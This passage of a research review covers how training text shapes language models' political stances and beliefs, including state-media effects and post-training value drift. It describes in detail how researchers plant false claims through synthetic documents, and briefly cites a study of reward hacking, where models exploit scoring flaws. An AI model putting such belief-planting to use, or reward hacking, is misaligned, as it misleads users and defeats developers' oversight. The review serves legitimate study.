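| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, final version | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

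The average is 0.88. Pythia's correlation isn't statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers.

The base version of OLMo 3, which had not been trained on any post-training data, had the same leanings as the later versions, although its stances were weaker. Post-training therefore can't have created those leanings. It may have strengthened them, because the stances in the SFT data are significantly stronger than those in the pretraining text on five of the eight policies. Only OLMo 3 has public data for every stage, so this finding comes from one family of models.

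### What the correlation leaves open

The collections are too similar for the correlations to link a model to its own training text. The scores of the four pretraining collections have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997. Because of that similarity, Falcon 2's correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb means that its correlation with the Pile must be between about 0.84 and 0.91, even though it was not trained on the Pile. The match could come from something common to most English web text, or from another influence that pushes models in the same direction.

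A high correlation also doesn't show that a model's stances are strongest where the text is most one-sided. If a model took the same side as the older Dolma on all eight policies, with equal strength each time, the correlation would still be 0.93. Nearly all of the reported match could therefore come from the direction of the stances alone.

That limits what the study can show about stability. The response to a single statement partly measures consistency, because it approaches 1 or −1 only if the model takes the same side in almost every wording and sample. But the average for a policy doesn't distinguish wavering answers from firm answers on opposite sides, as the first section explained. The study didn't measure robustness, since nobody argued with the models or gave them an opposing document.

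Ceron and colleagues themselves warn that their correlations do not show what would happen if somebody changed the data.

### Law and order

The issue of law and order is the study's best evidence that the strength of a model's stance follows its training text. Of all the issues, it had the weakest stance in the training collections, apart from the DPO data, and a very weak stance in every model except, apparently, Pythia. A score near zero for a collection means its documents are divided, so on this issue divided text coincides with apparently undecided models.

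A shortage of text does not explain the weak stance on law and order. In the appendix counts for three of the four pretraining collections, only liberal society had more documents that took a side. Liberal society had the most in all four, and a large majority of those documents took the same side (4,219 to 1,137 in the older Dolma). This policy includes women's rights and LGBTQ+ rights, on which the surveys found some of the steadiest answers. The comparison suggests that agreement among documents matters as well as their number, a possibility that the experiments on facts had not ruled out.

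Migration doesn't fit this explanation. By the same counts, text about a restrictive migration policy scored −0.17 in the older Dolma and −0.07 in the Pile, so it was about as divided as the text about law and order. But the OLMo 3 models and Falcon 2 opposed restrictive migration, and Ceron and colleagues single out only law and order as unusually weak. The counts for the current collections may differ, so this casts doubt on the explanation but doesn't refute it.

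The DPO data leaned more clearly to one side on law and order than most of the other collections, but the stance of the model trained on it stayed weak. This may be because the data includes rejected responses as well as preferred ones, so counting the positions in it doesn't show which way training pushed the model.

Measurement errors may also have made the text look more divided than it was, because mistakes in both directions pull a collection's score towards zero. GPT-5.4 mini was least precise on law and order, at 69%.

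The 2024 survey by Ceron and colleagues found a firmer leaning towards law and order in Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5. Several differences between the studies could explain this, including how they calculate scores. The 2024 score used only statements on which a model's stance stayed the same under every rewording, while the 2026 score averages all the answers. Suppose a model firmly supports law and order on eight of the 19 relevant statements, with a response of 0.9, and leans inconsistently towards opposition on the other eleven, with a response of −0.4. The 2026 method gives (7.2 − 4.4) / 19 = 0.15, which looks like no preference. The 2024 method would discard the eleven inconsistent statements and record only support.

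The two formulas also weight the statements differently. The 2024 formula totalled the 14 statements that favour law and order separately from the five that oppose it, so each of the five counted almost three times as much as each of the 14. The models are different too. Scoring OLMo 3 by the 2024 method would show how much of the change comes from the method. But it would not show whether text about law and order caused the older models' leaning, because the developers of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 have not released their training data.

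### Narrower issues: Supreme Court cases

A correlation across eight broad policies has only eight data points. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. One case concerned whether states could ban large religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each case, they searched five public collections of training text by keyword and had Llama 3 70B rate the documents from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour). They then asked eight models about each case in six wordings, with five answers to each wording.

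Two versions of the original OLMo had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the collection the Allen Institute for AI had used to train them. The text therefore accounts for about 32% to 40% of the variation between cases (the squares of the correlations). These correlations are much lower than the 0.88 for broad policies, perhaps because averaging many statements and documents removes noise that remains in a single case. The keyword search was also narrow, and found only 206 documents in Dolma for a case on lethal injection.

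Xu and colleagues also compared the models with between 1,500 and 2,158 people surveyed on the same questions. Most models showed no significant correlation with the public, with Democrats or with Republicans. Llama 3 70B was an exception, with a correlation of 0.48 with Democrats. Its correlation with RedPajama, a collection similar to its training text, was 0.53. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between these two figures using the Williams test, which accounts for both coming from the same 32 cases. GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo matched Dolma, RedPajama and a third collection significantly more closely than they matched people.

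GPT-4o's result has the same problem as the result for the eight policies. GPT-4o also matched the public collections, although OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. Xu and colleagues found no significant link between the models' answers and their post-training data. This is consistent with OLMo 3's early leanings but doesn't rule out an effect of post-training.

### Changing the text

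Experiments that continue a model's pretraining on chosen text can show cause and effect. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models that were already old, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then scored each model on the Political Compass, a questionnaire whose two axes run from −10 to 10.

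The models generally moved in the direction of the text. The largest shift was RoBERTa's, from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most shifts were small. When Feng and colleagues trained RoBERTa on more text and for longer, it didn't reach either extreme, and on economic questions it stayed near the centre. This is evidence of some robustness to further training, at least for this model and method.

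Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that a model's views on Chinese politics were easier to change. They trained versions of Llama 2 13B on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds: government-scripted news articles, other state-controlled news on similar topics and from similar dates, or ordinary web text. After standard post-training in English, they asked each version, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. The version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had smaller effects.

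The original model and the one trained on ordinary web text both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. The 80% figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, but in this example the answer reversed.

Llama 2 had learned from relatively little Chinese text, which may be why so few articles were enough. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had learned from much more English, and most of their views changed less. The two experiments used different models and measures, so they are only weak evidence that a large amount of earlier text makes a view harder to change. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and used mostly in one country.

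### Text that differs between languages

State-controlled text is common enough to affect ordinary pretraining. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text, for long passages that matched scripted articles or items from a Communist Party study app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was much higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, reaching 24% for one keyword. It was near the average for documents about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the material.

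The share can be even higher in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

If the training text in two languages disagrees, a model may answer the same question differently in each. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese and English, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, so translation alone doesn't explain the difference. Strong recent models also gave nearly identical answers about Swiss referendums in four languages.

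Messing, one of the researchers on the Chinese study, repeated its main tests with current, more capable models, and all of them still gave more pro-government answers about Chinese politics in Chinese than in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers tended to be in its language compared with English (a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries that are home to most speakers of their language). Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

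The comparison between countries can't isolate the effect of state media, because countries with less press freedom may differ in other ways, including how much critical writing their censors remove. The Llama experiment makes state media a plausible cause but can't show how much of the gap in commercial models it explains. Still, this is the clearest case so far in which differences within the training text coincide with inconsistent answers between languages, even when a model's answers within each language are stable.

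### Disagreement within one language

A difference between languages is easier to trace to the training text than a difference between topics such as women's rights and euthanasia, because each language has its own body of text. Within one language, researchers would need to measure, for many topics, how evenly the text is divided between opposing views and how much a model's answers vary.

Xu and colleagues came close to comparing disagreement among documents with variation in a model's answers. They had ratings of the documents and 30 answers for each of 32 cases, but they averaged the ratings, which hides disagreement. A case would score 3 if every document were neutral, and also if half strongly supported the decision and half strongly opposed it. They suggest that later work could test whether the uncertainty in a model's answers reflects how ambiguous opinion is on a contentious topic.

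*ConsistencyAI* (2025) studies variation in answers by comparing the facts that models give to users from different demographic groups. Average consistency ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across topics, with higher scores meaning more similar answers. Housing costs in America had the lowest score, slightly below abortion access and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The paper attributes the differences to sensitive subjects and to topics with many different sources, but it does not measure the training text. Another possible explanation for the housing score is that costs vary by city and month, so a model can give two users different facts that are both correct.

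## Experiments that plant beliefs through training documents

Correlations between training text and answers can't show why some views are harder to change than others, because a claim that many documents repeat usually also has wide agreement and many other claims that build on it. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by planting a new claim in a model. They write all the documents that support the claim, so they control the evidence for it. The evidence against it comes from the model's earlier training, and researchers can vary the amount by choosing claims that contradict more or less of what the model learned then.

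Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and another was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Many recipes contradict the baking claim, and many textbooks contradict the gravity claim. Much of astronomy also depends on the real law of gravity, whereas little else depends on the baking temperature.

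Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the sun as Earth is. Under the real law of gravity, a planet's year is proportional to its distance to the power of 1.5, so Jupiter's should last 5.2^1.5 = 11.9 Earth years, which it does. Under an inverse cube law that left Earth's year unchanged, Jupiter's would last 5.2² = 27 Earth years. A model that accepts the cube law also has to reject the known length of Jupiter's year or explain it some other way.

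### How the researchers planted the claims

In *synthetic document finetuning*, researchers train a model on generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds. A language model then listed types of document (academic papers, news articles, textbooks), proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, and cost roughly $80 per claim.

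The researchers mixed 40,000 ordinary web documents with the synthetic ones and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. The tag was part of the model's input, but the model did not learn to produce it. Without these two precautions, the model tended to mention the planted claim in answers to unrelated questions. The researchers retrained each copy of the model on one claim and changed only a small set of added weights.

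The claims fall into four grades of plausibility. The cutoff is the date at which the model's original training text ends.

| Grade | Number of claims | Example | What the model already knows against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped the tariffs of April 2025 within days | Nothing |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 | Reports of the real event |
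| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Bakers bake cakes at 450°F; gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge of the world |

The baking and gravity claims are both in the egregious grade, so a comparison between grades can't show how they differ.

For comparison, the researchers also tried two other methods. The first was a system prompt. Another model wrote 20 for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, which edits a model's weights directly to attach a new answer to a subject.

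### Does the model use the claim?

A model that has only memorised a sentence can repeat it but may not apply it. Slocum and colleagues therefore set tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it. For the baking claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance costs, which vary with oven temperature. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

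The retrained models used the planted claims consistently in practical tasks, except when the claims were egregious. The effects could extend to distantly related questions. For instance, the model with the gravity claim changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models with a system prompt did similarly well on these tests, but direct weight editing mostly failed.

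Although all the documents were in English, the models repeated the planted false claims just as often when the researchers asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Learning something in only one language is therefore not enough to make a model's answers differ between languages, as they do on Chinese politics. Such differences may also require text in the other language that contradicts what the model learned.

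### Does the claim survive a challenge?

Slocum and colleagues tested whether planted claims held up when challenged. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They showed it a text containing the claim and asked what was wrong with the text. They had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. Most planted claims survived all of these tests, and the failures were mainly among the egregious ones. Claims given in a system prompt often failed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found the same weakness in models trained to accept facts from their prompts.

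The researchers planted six of the false claims in Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before answering. Letting it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens had a negligible effect on its answers, and it changed its answer partway through at most 10% of the time. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes, but its final answer was still 450°F.

The debates may make the claims look more robust than they are. In the published debate about Kansas, the opponent never mentions that voters actually rejected the amendment, with 59% against. It objects instead that a 52% to 48% win was too narrow to change the law so quickly, which the model easily answered because narrow wins do change laws.

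Documents had much more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true version, the retrained models often abandoned the planted claim. But when it returned the false account, the original model moved towards that account by a comparable amount for most grades. The planted claims were therefore robust to argument but not to documents, much like the facts in the experiments on knowledge conflicts.

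### Does the model represent the claim as true?

The researchers also trained a probe on the models' internal activations, using 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, such as whether a certain airline is a company, and applied it to the planted claims. For most claims outside the egregious grade, the probe classified the planted version as true and the original fact as false. It gave similar results for claims from a system prompt, which models often abandon under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence that a belief is robust.

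In a stricter test of whether any probe could tell planted falsehoods from truths, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 facts that they hadn't planted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe detected none of the false claims about events after the cutoff, two of the five about events before it, and most of the other false claims.

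A probe's ability to detect a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. When the researchers broke the probe down into simpler features, some responded to false statements or hypothetical scenarios, but others responded to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than web text does, so the probe may have been partly detecting their style.

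### Why a model can use a law and then reject it

The gravity claim gave the most puzzling result. The retrained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to critique a text that used it.

The two requests probably draw on different parts of what the model knows. A physics problem requires a formula, and after training on 40,000 documents, the model is most likely to use the cube law. Nothing in the problem requires the model to check it. A request for a critique implies that the text contains an error, so the model has to compare the text with everything else it has learned. Its knowledge of planetary orbits, tides and the original formula contradicts the line that gives the cube law.

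The planted claim that the Kansas amendment had passed conflicted with little else the model had learned, because a single election result has few consequences that a model could check it against. In the published critique, the model looked for an error, made a muddled complaint about when a six-week abortion ban took effect, and repeated the planted claim.

The gravity model's view was inconsistent by the definitions in the first section. If researchers had asked only for the formula, they would have recorded a firm belief in the cube law. Stances may also appear firm when they are inconsistent, since a model can give a settled answer to a familiar question and a different one when asked to find faults in that answer.

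### Which documents plant a claim best

To find out which features of the documents matter, the researchers began with documents that contradicted the description of the false world in places, mentioned the claim only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as "[Name Here]". Another model then fixed one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents agree with the description and stating the claim more directly each helped substantially, while making the documents look realistic mattered much less.

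How credible the documents seemed hardly mattered either. The results were the same whether they cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none. This is surprising because earlier work had suggested that models learn more from sources that look reliable. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

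The researchers put a notice at the top of every document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, but this weakened belief only in the egregious claims. In another version, they used training conversations in which they told the model that the claim was false and instructed it to pretend that it was true. After training, without the instruction, the model didn't believe the claim at all. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned to play a role without changing its ordinary answers.

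With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, training on more kinds of document made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found a similar pattern. Training on one repeated sentence left a large gap in accuracy on questions that required a model to apply the fact or combine it with others. Training on varied examples, including restatements and implications, narrowed the gap to 3 to 4 percentage points.

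Belief in the false claims usually emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. The 6,400 scripted news articles that shifted Llama 2's answers about China fall within that range of documents. Belief in the egregious claims kept rising with more documents after belief in the plausible ones had levelled off.

### What predicts failure

The researchers assigned the four grades by their own judgement, so they also looked for a measurement that would predict which claims fail to take hold. They first asked the original model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10, but these ratings were a weak predictor. They then gave it multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. That probability explained close to 60% of the variation between claims on most tests (*r*² near 0.6).

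So a model's confidence in the truth, measured before training, predicts fairly well how much it will resist a falsehood, but doesn't explain where that confidence comes from. A model could be sure that cakes bake at 350°F because it has read so many recipes, and sure of the inverse square law because the law fits so much else it has learned.

### Repetition, errors and rare facts

Synthetic documents add evidence to a model that is already trained, so researchers can control all the evidence only by training a model from scratch on text they have written. This also lets them study why a model relies on what it learned in training in some cases and on the text in its prompt in others.

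In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained models on images of handwritten characters. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) recounts that the models learned to use examples in their context when the training data was "bursty", with the same items clustering together, and skewed, with a few common items and many rare ones. Ordinary language has both properties.

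Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, applied this approach to facts. They invented 50,000 people, each with a date of birth, birthplace, university and subject of study, and trained a small language model on short biographies of them. During training, they tested whether the model could recall the facts, whether it could read facts about unfamiliar people from a passage, and which source it followed when a passage contradicted what it had learned.

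When each fact appeared only once in a document, the model learned to recall facts but not to read them from a passage. It learned both skills when each document contained two differently worded biographies of the same person, because it could copy the facts in the second biography from the first. But when a passage contradicted its training data, this model nearly always followed the passage, even on facts it had learned very well.

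A few errors changed this. The researchers replaced 1% of the values in the first biography with random ones and left the second biography correct. As the model's recall improved, it began to prefer its memory. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a share *p* of the values in the first biography is wrong, then

accuracy of copying = 1 − *p*

With *p* = 1%, copying is right 99% of the time, so memory becomes more reliable once its accuracy exceeds 99%. By the end of training, the model gave the correct value an average probability of 0.997. With *p* = 5%, the threshold is only 95%, and the model did switch to memory sooner when there were more errors. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) makes a related distinction between how often text repeats and how reliable the repetition is.

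After the switch, the model largely lost the ability to read facts about people it had never encountered. Skewed data prevented much of this loss. The researchers made a person's frequency inversely proportional to their rank, so the most common person appeared ten times as often as the tenth most common. The model couldn't memorise facts about the rarest people well, so it had to keep using passages. The table shows how accurately it read facts about unfamiliar people at the end of training.

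| Wrong values in the first biography | All people equally common | Skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

With skewed data and 1% errors, the model came to rely on its memory for the most common 5% of people but kept following the passage for the rarest 5%, even in some cases where it could recall the right answer. This reproduces the popularity effect seen in commercial models, with frequency as the only difference between people.

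Without errors in the training text, frequent exposure to a fact was not enough to make a model keep its answer when a passage contradicted it. For the people who appeared most often in training, the model trained on error-free text kept its own answer in 19.5% of conflicts and followed the passage in 69.5%. The model trained on text with 1% errors kept its own answer in 97% and followed the passage in under 2%. Whether a model keeps a fact when its context contradicts it therefore depends on how well the model has learned the fact and how much training has taught it to rely on context.

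The researchers scattered these errors at random across everyone in the documents, which taught the model that passages in general are slightly unreliable. Text about euthanasia is different because its writers disagree with each other, and there is no correct version for the model to learn. The experiment can't show whether that kind of disagreement makes a model's stance weaker or stronger.

Larger models show some of the same behaviour. Kim and colleagues gave Pythia and the original OLMo false capitals for real countries at different points in pretraining. Both followed the context at first and relied more on memory later, and the largest Pythia models relied on memory most by the end. But larger models don't rely more on memory in every task. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples in which positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones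 "positive". Small models stuck to the usual meanings, while large ones often followed the examples.

Later training can also undo this preference. After training on instructions and responses, Pythia 6.9B kept the true capital in 18% of conflicts, down from 87%, and OLMo 7B in 21%, down from 55%. This may help explain why finished assistants such as GPT-5.5, which their developers have trained to use the text that a user supplies, follow a false sentence so readily.

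### Many repetitions or many connections?

The two main explanations for why a belief becomes hard to change are repetition and connection. In the first, the model has encountered the claim so often that a little new text makes no difference. In the second, many of the model's other beliefs depend on the claim, so the model keeps returning to it.

The planting experiments mostly do not separate how much training text contradicts a claim from how much else depends on it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the egregious claims as having far-reaching implications and probably contradicting a lot of training text. The Kansas claim is easier to plant than the gravity claim, but the training text contains fewer reports of one state's referendum than statements of Newton's law, and less depends on the referendum, so either difference could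 be the reason.

The best evidence that repetition strengthens beliefs comes from the invented biographies. Nothing else in that text depended on a person's date of birth, but the model's belief about the date was still more robust when the person appeared more often. Repetition can therefore make a belief robust even when no other facts depend on it, at least against a contradicting document.

The evidence for connection is less direct. The gravity model's different answers fit this explanation well, since a critique prompts a model to check a claim against related knowledge. Repetition could also explain them, because the original formula could have remained in the weights until a critique brought it out. The baking claim could help distinguish the two explanations, since it contradicts many recipes but few other beliefs. Qwen's answer of 450°F after long reasoning suggests that a heavily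 repeated fact can be replaced when few other beliefs depend on it, but that result came from a different model and a different test.

Repeating the same documents can be less effective at planting a belief than training on varied ones. Slocum and colleagues kept the length of training fixed but used 2,000 distinct documents repeated many times instead of 40,000 used once each. Belief in the more plausible claims was unaffected, but belief in an egregious claim, that programmers routinely skip code marked with an "ignore below" comment, was 50% instead of 80%. A claim that contradicts strong prior knowledge seems to need varied documents, perhaps because they connect it to more of what the model knows.

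The case for repetition is stronger, because only repetition has had a controlled test. Researchers could run a similar test of the effect of connections between facts by inventing people whose facts depend on one another, such as a date of birth that fixes a school year and a retirement date, and stating every fact equally often. They could also test whether planting one fact changes the model's related beliefs. For each of three false facts, *What happens when you train models on false facts* lists 20 beliefs to check, all of which should become more likely once the model accepts the false fact.

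Both explanations could apply to women's rights. Text in favour of equal pay is common, and the position also follows from a general principle of equality that supports many other views. A model's related views conflict on euthanasia, because a person's right to choose is a reason to allow it and the protection of vulnerable people is a reason to restrict it. None of these experiments has tested either explanation on stances.

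### Late training and pretraining

A claim planted late may not behave like a view formed in pretraining. A model learns a historical fact gradually, from text that is mostly about other things. The planting experiments instead took models that were already assistants and trained them on 20 million tokens about a single subject. After this concentrated training, the models often named the planted claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. In models trained without the two precautions, the subject showed up in internal activity even while they processed unrelated web pages.

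These traces could bias the results in either direction. Recent and intensive training may make the model produce a planted claim more readily than an ordinary belief, which would exaggerate the claim's robustness. But the older belief also remains in the weights and can resurface when somebody asks for a critique, which would make the planted claim look less robust. A model that had learned the cube law from the beginning would have no inverse square law to return to. The experiment with invented biographies avoids this problem because the model learned everything in one run, but that model was far smaller than any assistant.

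### Planting values

Slocum and colleagues planted only factual claims and list values as something still to test. The Kansas claim concerns the result of a vote on abortion, so a model could accept it without changing its stance on whether abortion should be legal.

The closest test so far is *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which studies *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, which is ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used per claim. The documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. Training on them did not protect the model from the wider misbehaviour.

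This result suggests that a planted value may not determine what a model learns next. It doesn't show whether the model would have defended the value in an argument, and the documents also made a factual claim about what helps developers. A preference could be tested without a factual claim, but preferences are hard to put into documents of this kind. For example, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) uses text that treats bears as the world's most beloved animal. A model could learn that people love bears without coming to favour bears itself.

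The same problem would arise with euthanasia. Documents that treat support for assisted dying as widespread would teach a model about public opinion, while documents that argue for it would give the model reasons to support it. Researchers could train separate copies of a model on each kind, vary the share of documents on the opposing side, then measure how consistent and robust the resulting stance is.

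## Experiments on post-training

Developers rarely set out to give a model opinions in post-training. Most of the data is meant to teach it to follow instructions, but the model can still learn stances from the responses it imitates. Ceron and colleagues found the same leanings in OLMo 3 before and after post-training, but they did not vary the data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained the same base models on different data with different algorithms and measured the models' stances throughout.

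The experiments used two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3, ranging from 3 to 8 billion parameters. The 550 test questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, came from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for language models. At each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The average of these probabilities is the model's stance on the topic, and the change between two checkpoints is the *drift*. Drift measures how robust a stance is to further training, not how consistent the answers are.

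### Two datasets, two stances on immigration

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers compared two public datasets, neither of which is meant to teach political views. WildChat contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Alpaca contains tasks and responses that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

The same base model, Llama 3 3B, learned different stances on immigration from WildChat and Alpaca. Training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the share of neutral answers was already close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer (0.01) but raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15.

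The datasets themselves differ in the same way. Bhatia and colleagues retrieved the training examples that most resembled their test questions and classified the stance of each. In WildChat, 72.3% of these examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. They then examined a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples more closely, of which 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. The model therefore learned much of its neutrality from ChatGPT's refusals.

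The datasets also differ in size and subject matter, so stance may not be the only cause. Still, a developer who chose between them for general usefulness would also be choosing between a model that avoids taking sides on immigration and one that tends to support it.

### What PPO, DPO and SimPO optimize

The next step was preference optimization with three algorithms. PPO first trains a separate reward model on people's preferences, then adjusts the language model to maximize

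average reward − β × KL(model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler term grows as the model's responses become less like those of the starting model, which here is the fine-tuned model. The setting β determines the weight of this penalty, so a large β keeps the model's responses close to the starting model's.

DPO needs no reward model. For each pair of responses, it compares the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one with the same odds in the starting model:

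loss = −ln σ(β × *m*), where *m* = ln(odds now / odds at the start)

Here σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. At the start, *m* is 0 and the loss is ln 2. Training lowers the loss by raising the odds of the preferred response.

To see what β does here, suppose people disagree, and a share *p* of the comparisons prefer answer A to answer B. The average loss is lowest when σ(β × *m*) = *p*, which gives

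final odds of A = starting odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

With 60% of comparisons favouring A and β = 0.1, the odds of choosing A grow by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that began evenly split would then choose A about 98% of the time. With β = 0.5, the factor is 1.5^2 = 2.25, and the model would choose A 69% of the time. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its starting point.

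*Value Drifts* incorrectly says that smaller values of β keep a model closer to its starting point in DPO. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the software library that the researchers used, gives the usual account that a higher β means less divergence. The paper's description of PPO matches the usual account, and DPO's β comes from the same penalty. Bhatia and colleagues report that an experiment with different values of β confirmed their description. A smaller β could have that effect in a run that stops far from the optimum, because β also scales the gradient, but this would not be a general property of DPO.

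SimPO drops the starting model from the calculation and compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses:

loss = −ln σ(β × (average for preferred − average for rejected) − γ)

The margin γ is the amount by which the preferred response should outscore the other. If the averages are −0.9 and −1.2, and β = 2 and γ = 0.5 as in the paper, the expression inside σ is 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1 and the loss is 0.64. As the gap between the responses widens, the loss approaches zero and training has less effect.

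### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues applied all three algorithms to two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and concluded that this training caused little or no drift. The table shows how the probabilities of supportive and neutral answers changed after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO (support / neutral) | DPO (support / neutral) | SimPO (support / neutral) |
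|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 / −0.05 | +0.07 / −0.13 | +0.11 / −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 / −0.10 | +0.02 / −0.12 | +0.18 / −0.17 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 / −0.18 | +0.01 / −0.10 | +0.27 / −0.24 |

"Minimal" fairly describes the change in stance on abortion under PPO, but not the change on climate. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, more than the 0.15 by which fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised support on immigration. Under both PPO and SimPO, the stance on climate change moved more than twice as far as the stance on abortion. There was no such difference under DPO.

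The researchers attribute the small drifts to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected responses usually take the same side. Most pairs differ in length, tone or style, so training a model to prefer one response over the other teaches it little about which side to take on immigration or abortion.

This doesn't explain why the stance on climate change moved as far as it did. One possible explanation is that raters preferred helpful answers to refusals. A model that stops refusing to discuss climate change will probably recommend acting on it, while a model that stops refusing to discuss abortion may set out both sides and remain neutral. Training on preferences about helpfulness could therefore change a model's stance on one topic but not the other, though Bhatia and colleagues did not test this.

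### Preference data that takes sides

To test their explanation, the researchers had a Qwen model write 9,453 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair clearly supporting a position and the other clearly opposing it. In one experiment, they always used the supporting response as the preferred one for training, and in the other they always used the opposing one.

DPO on this data greatly changed the stances of both models, which had first been trained on WildChat. The first figure in each table cell is the rise in support when the preferred responses expressed support, and the second is the rise in opposition when they expressed opposition.

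| Topic | Llama 3 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.84 / +0.90 | +0.85 / +0.62 |
| Economic and social policy | +0.77 / +0.63 | +0.75 / +0.23 |
| Immigration | +0.53 / +0.46 | +0.56 / +0.16 |
| Climate change action | +0.44 / +0.57 | +0.37 / +0.08 |
| Gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights | +0.42 / +0.61 | +0.32 / +0.33 |
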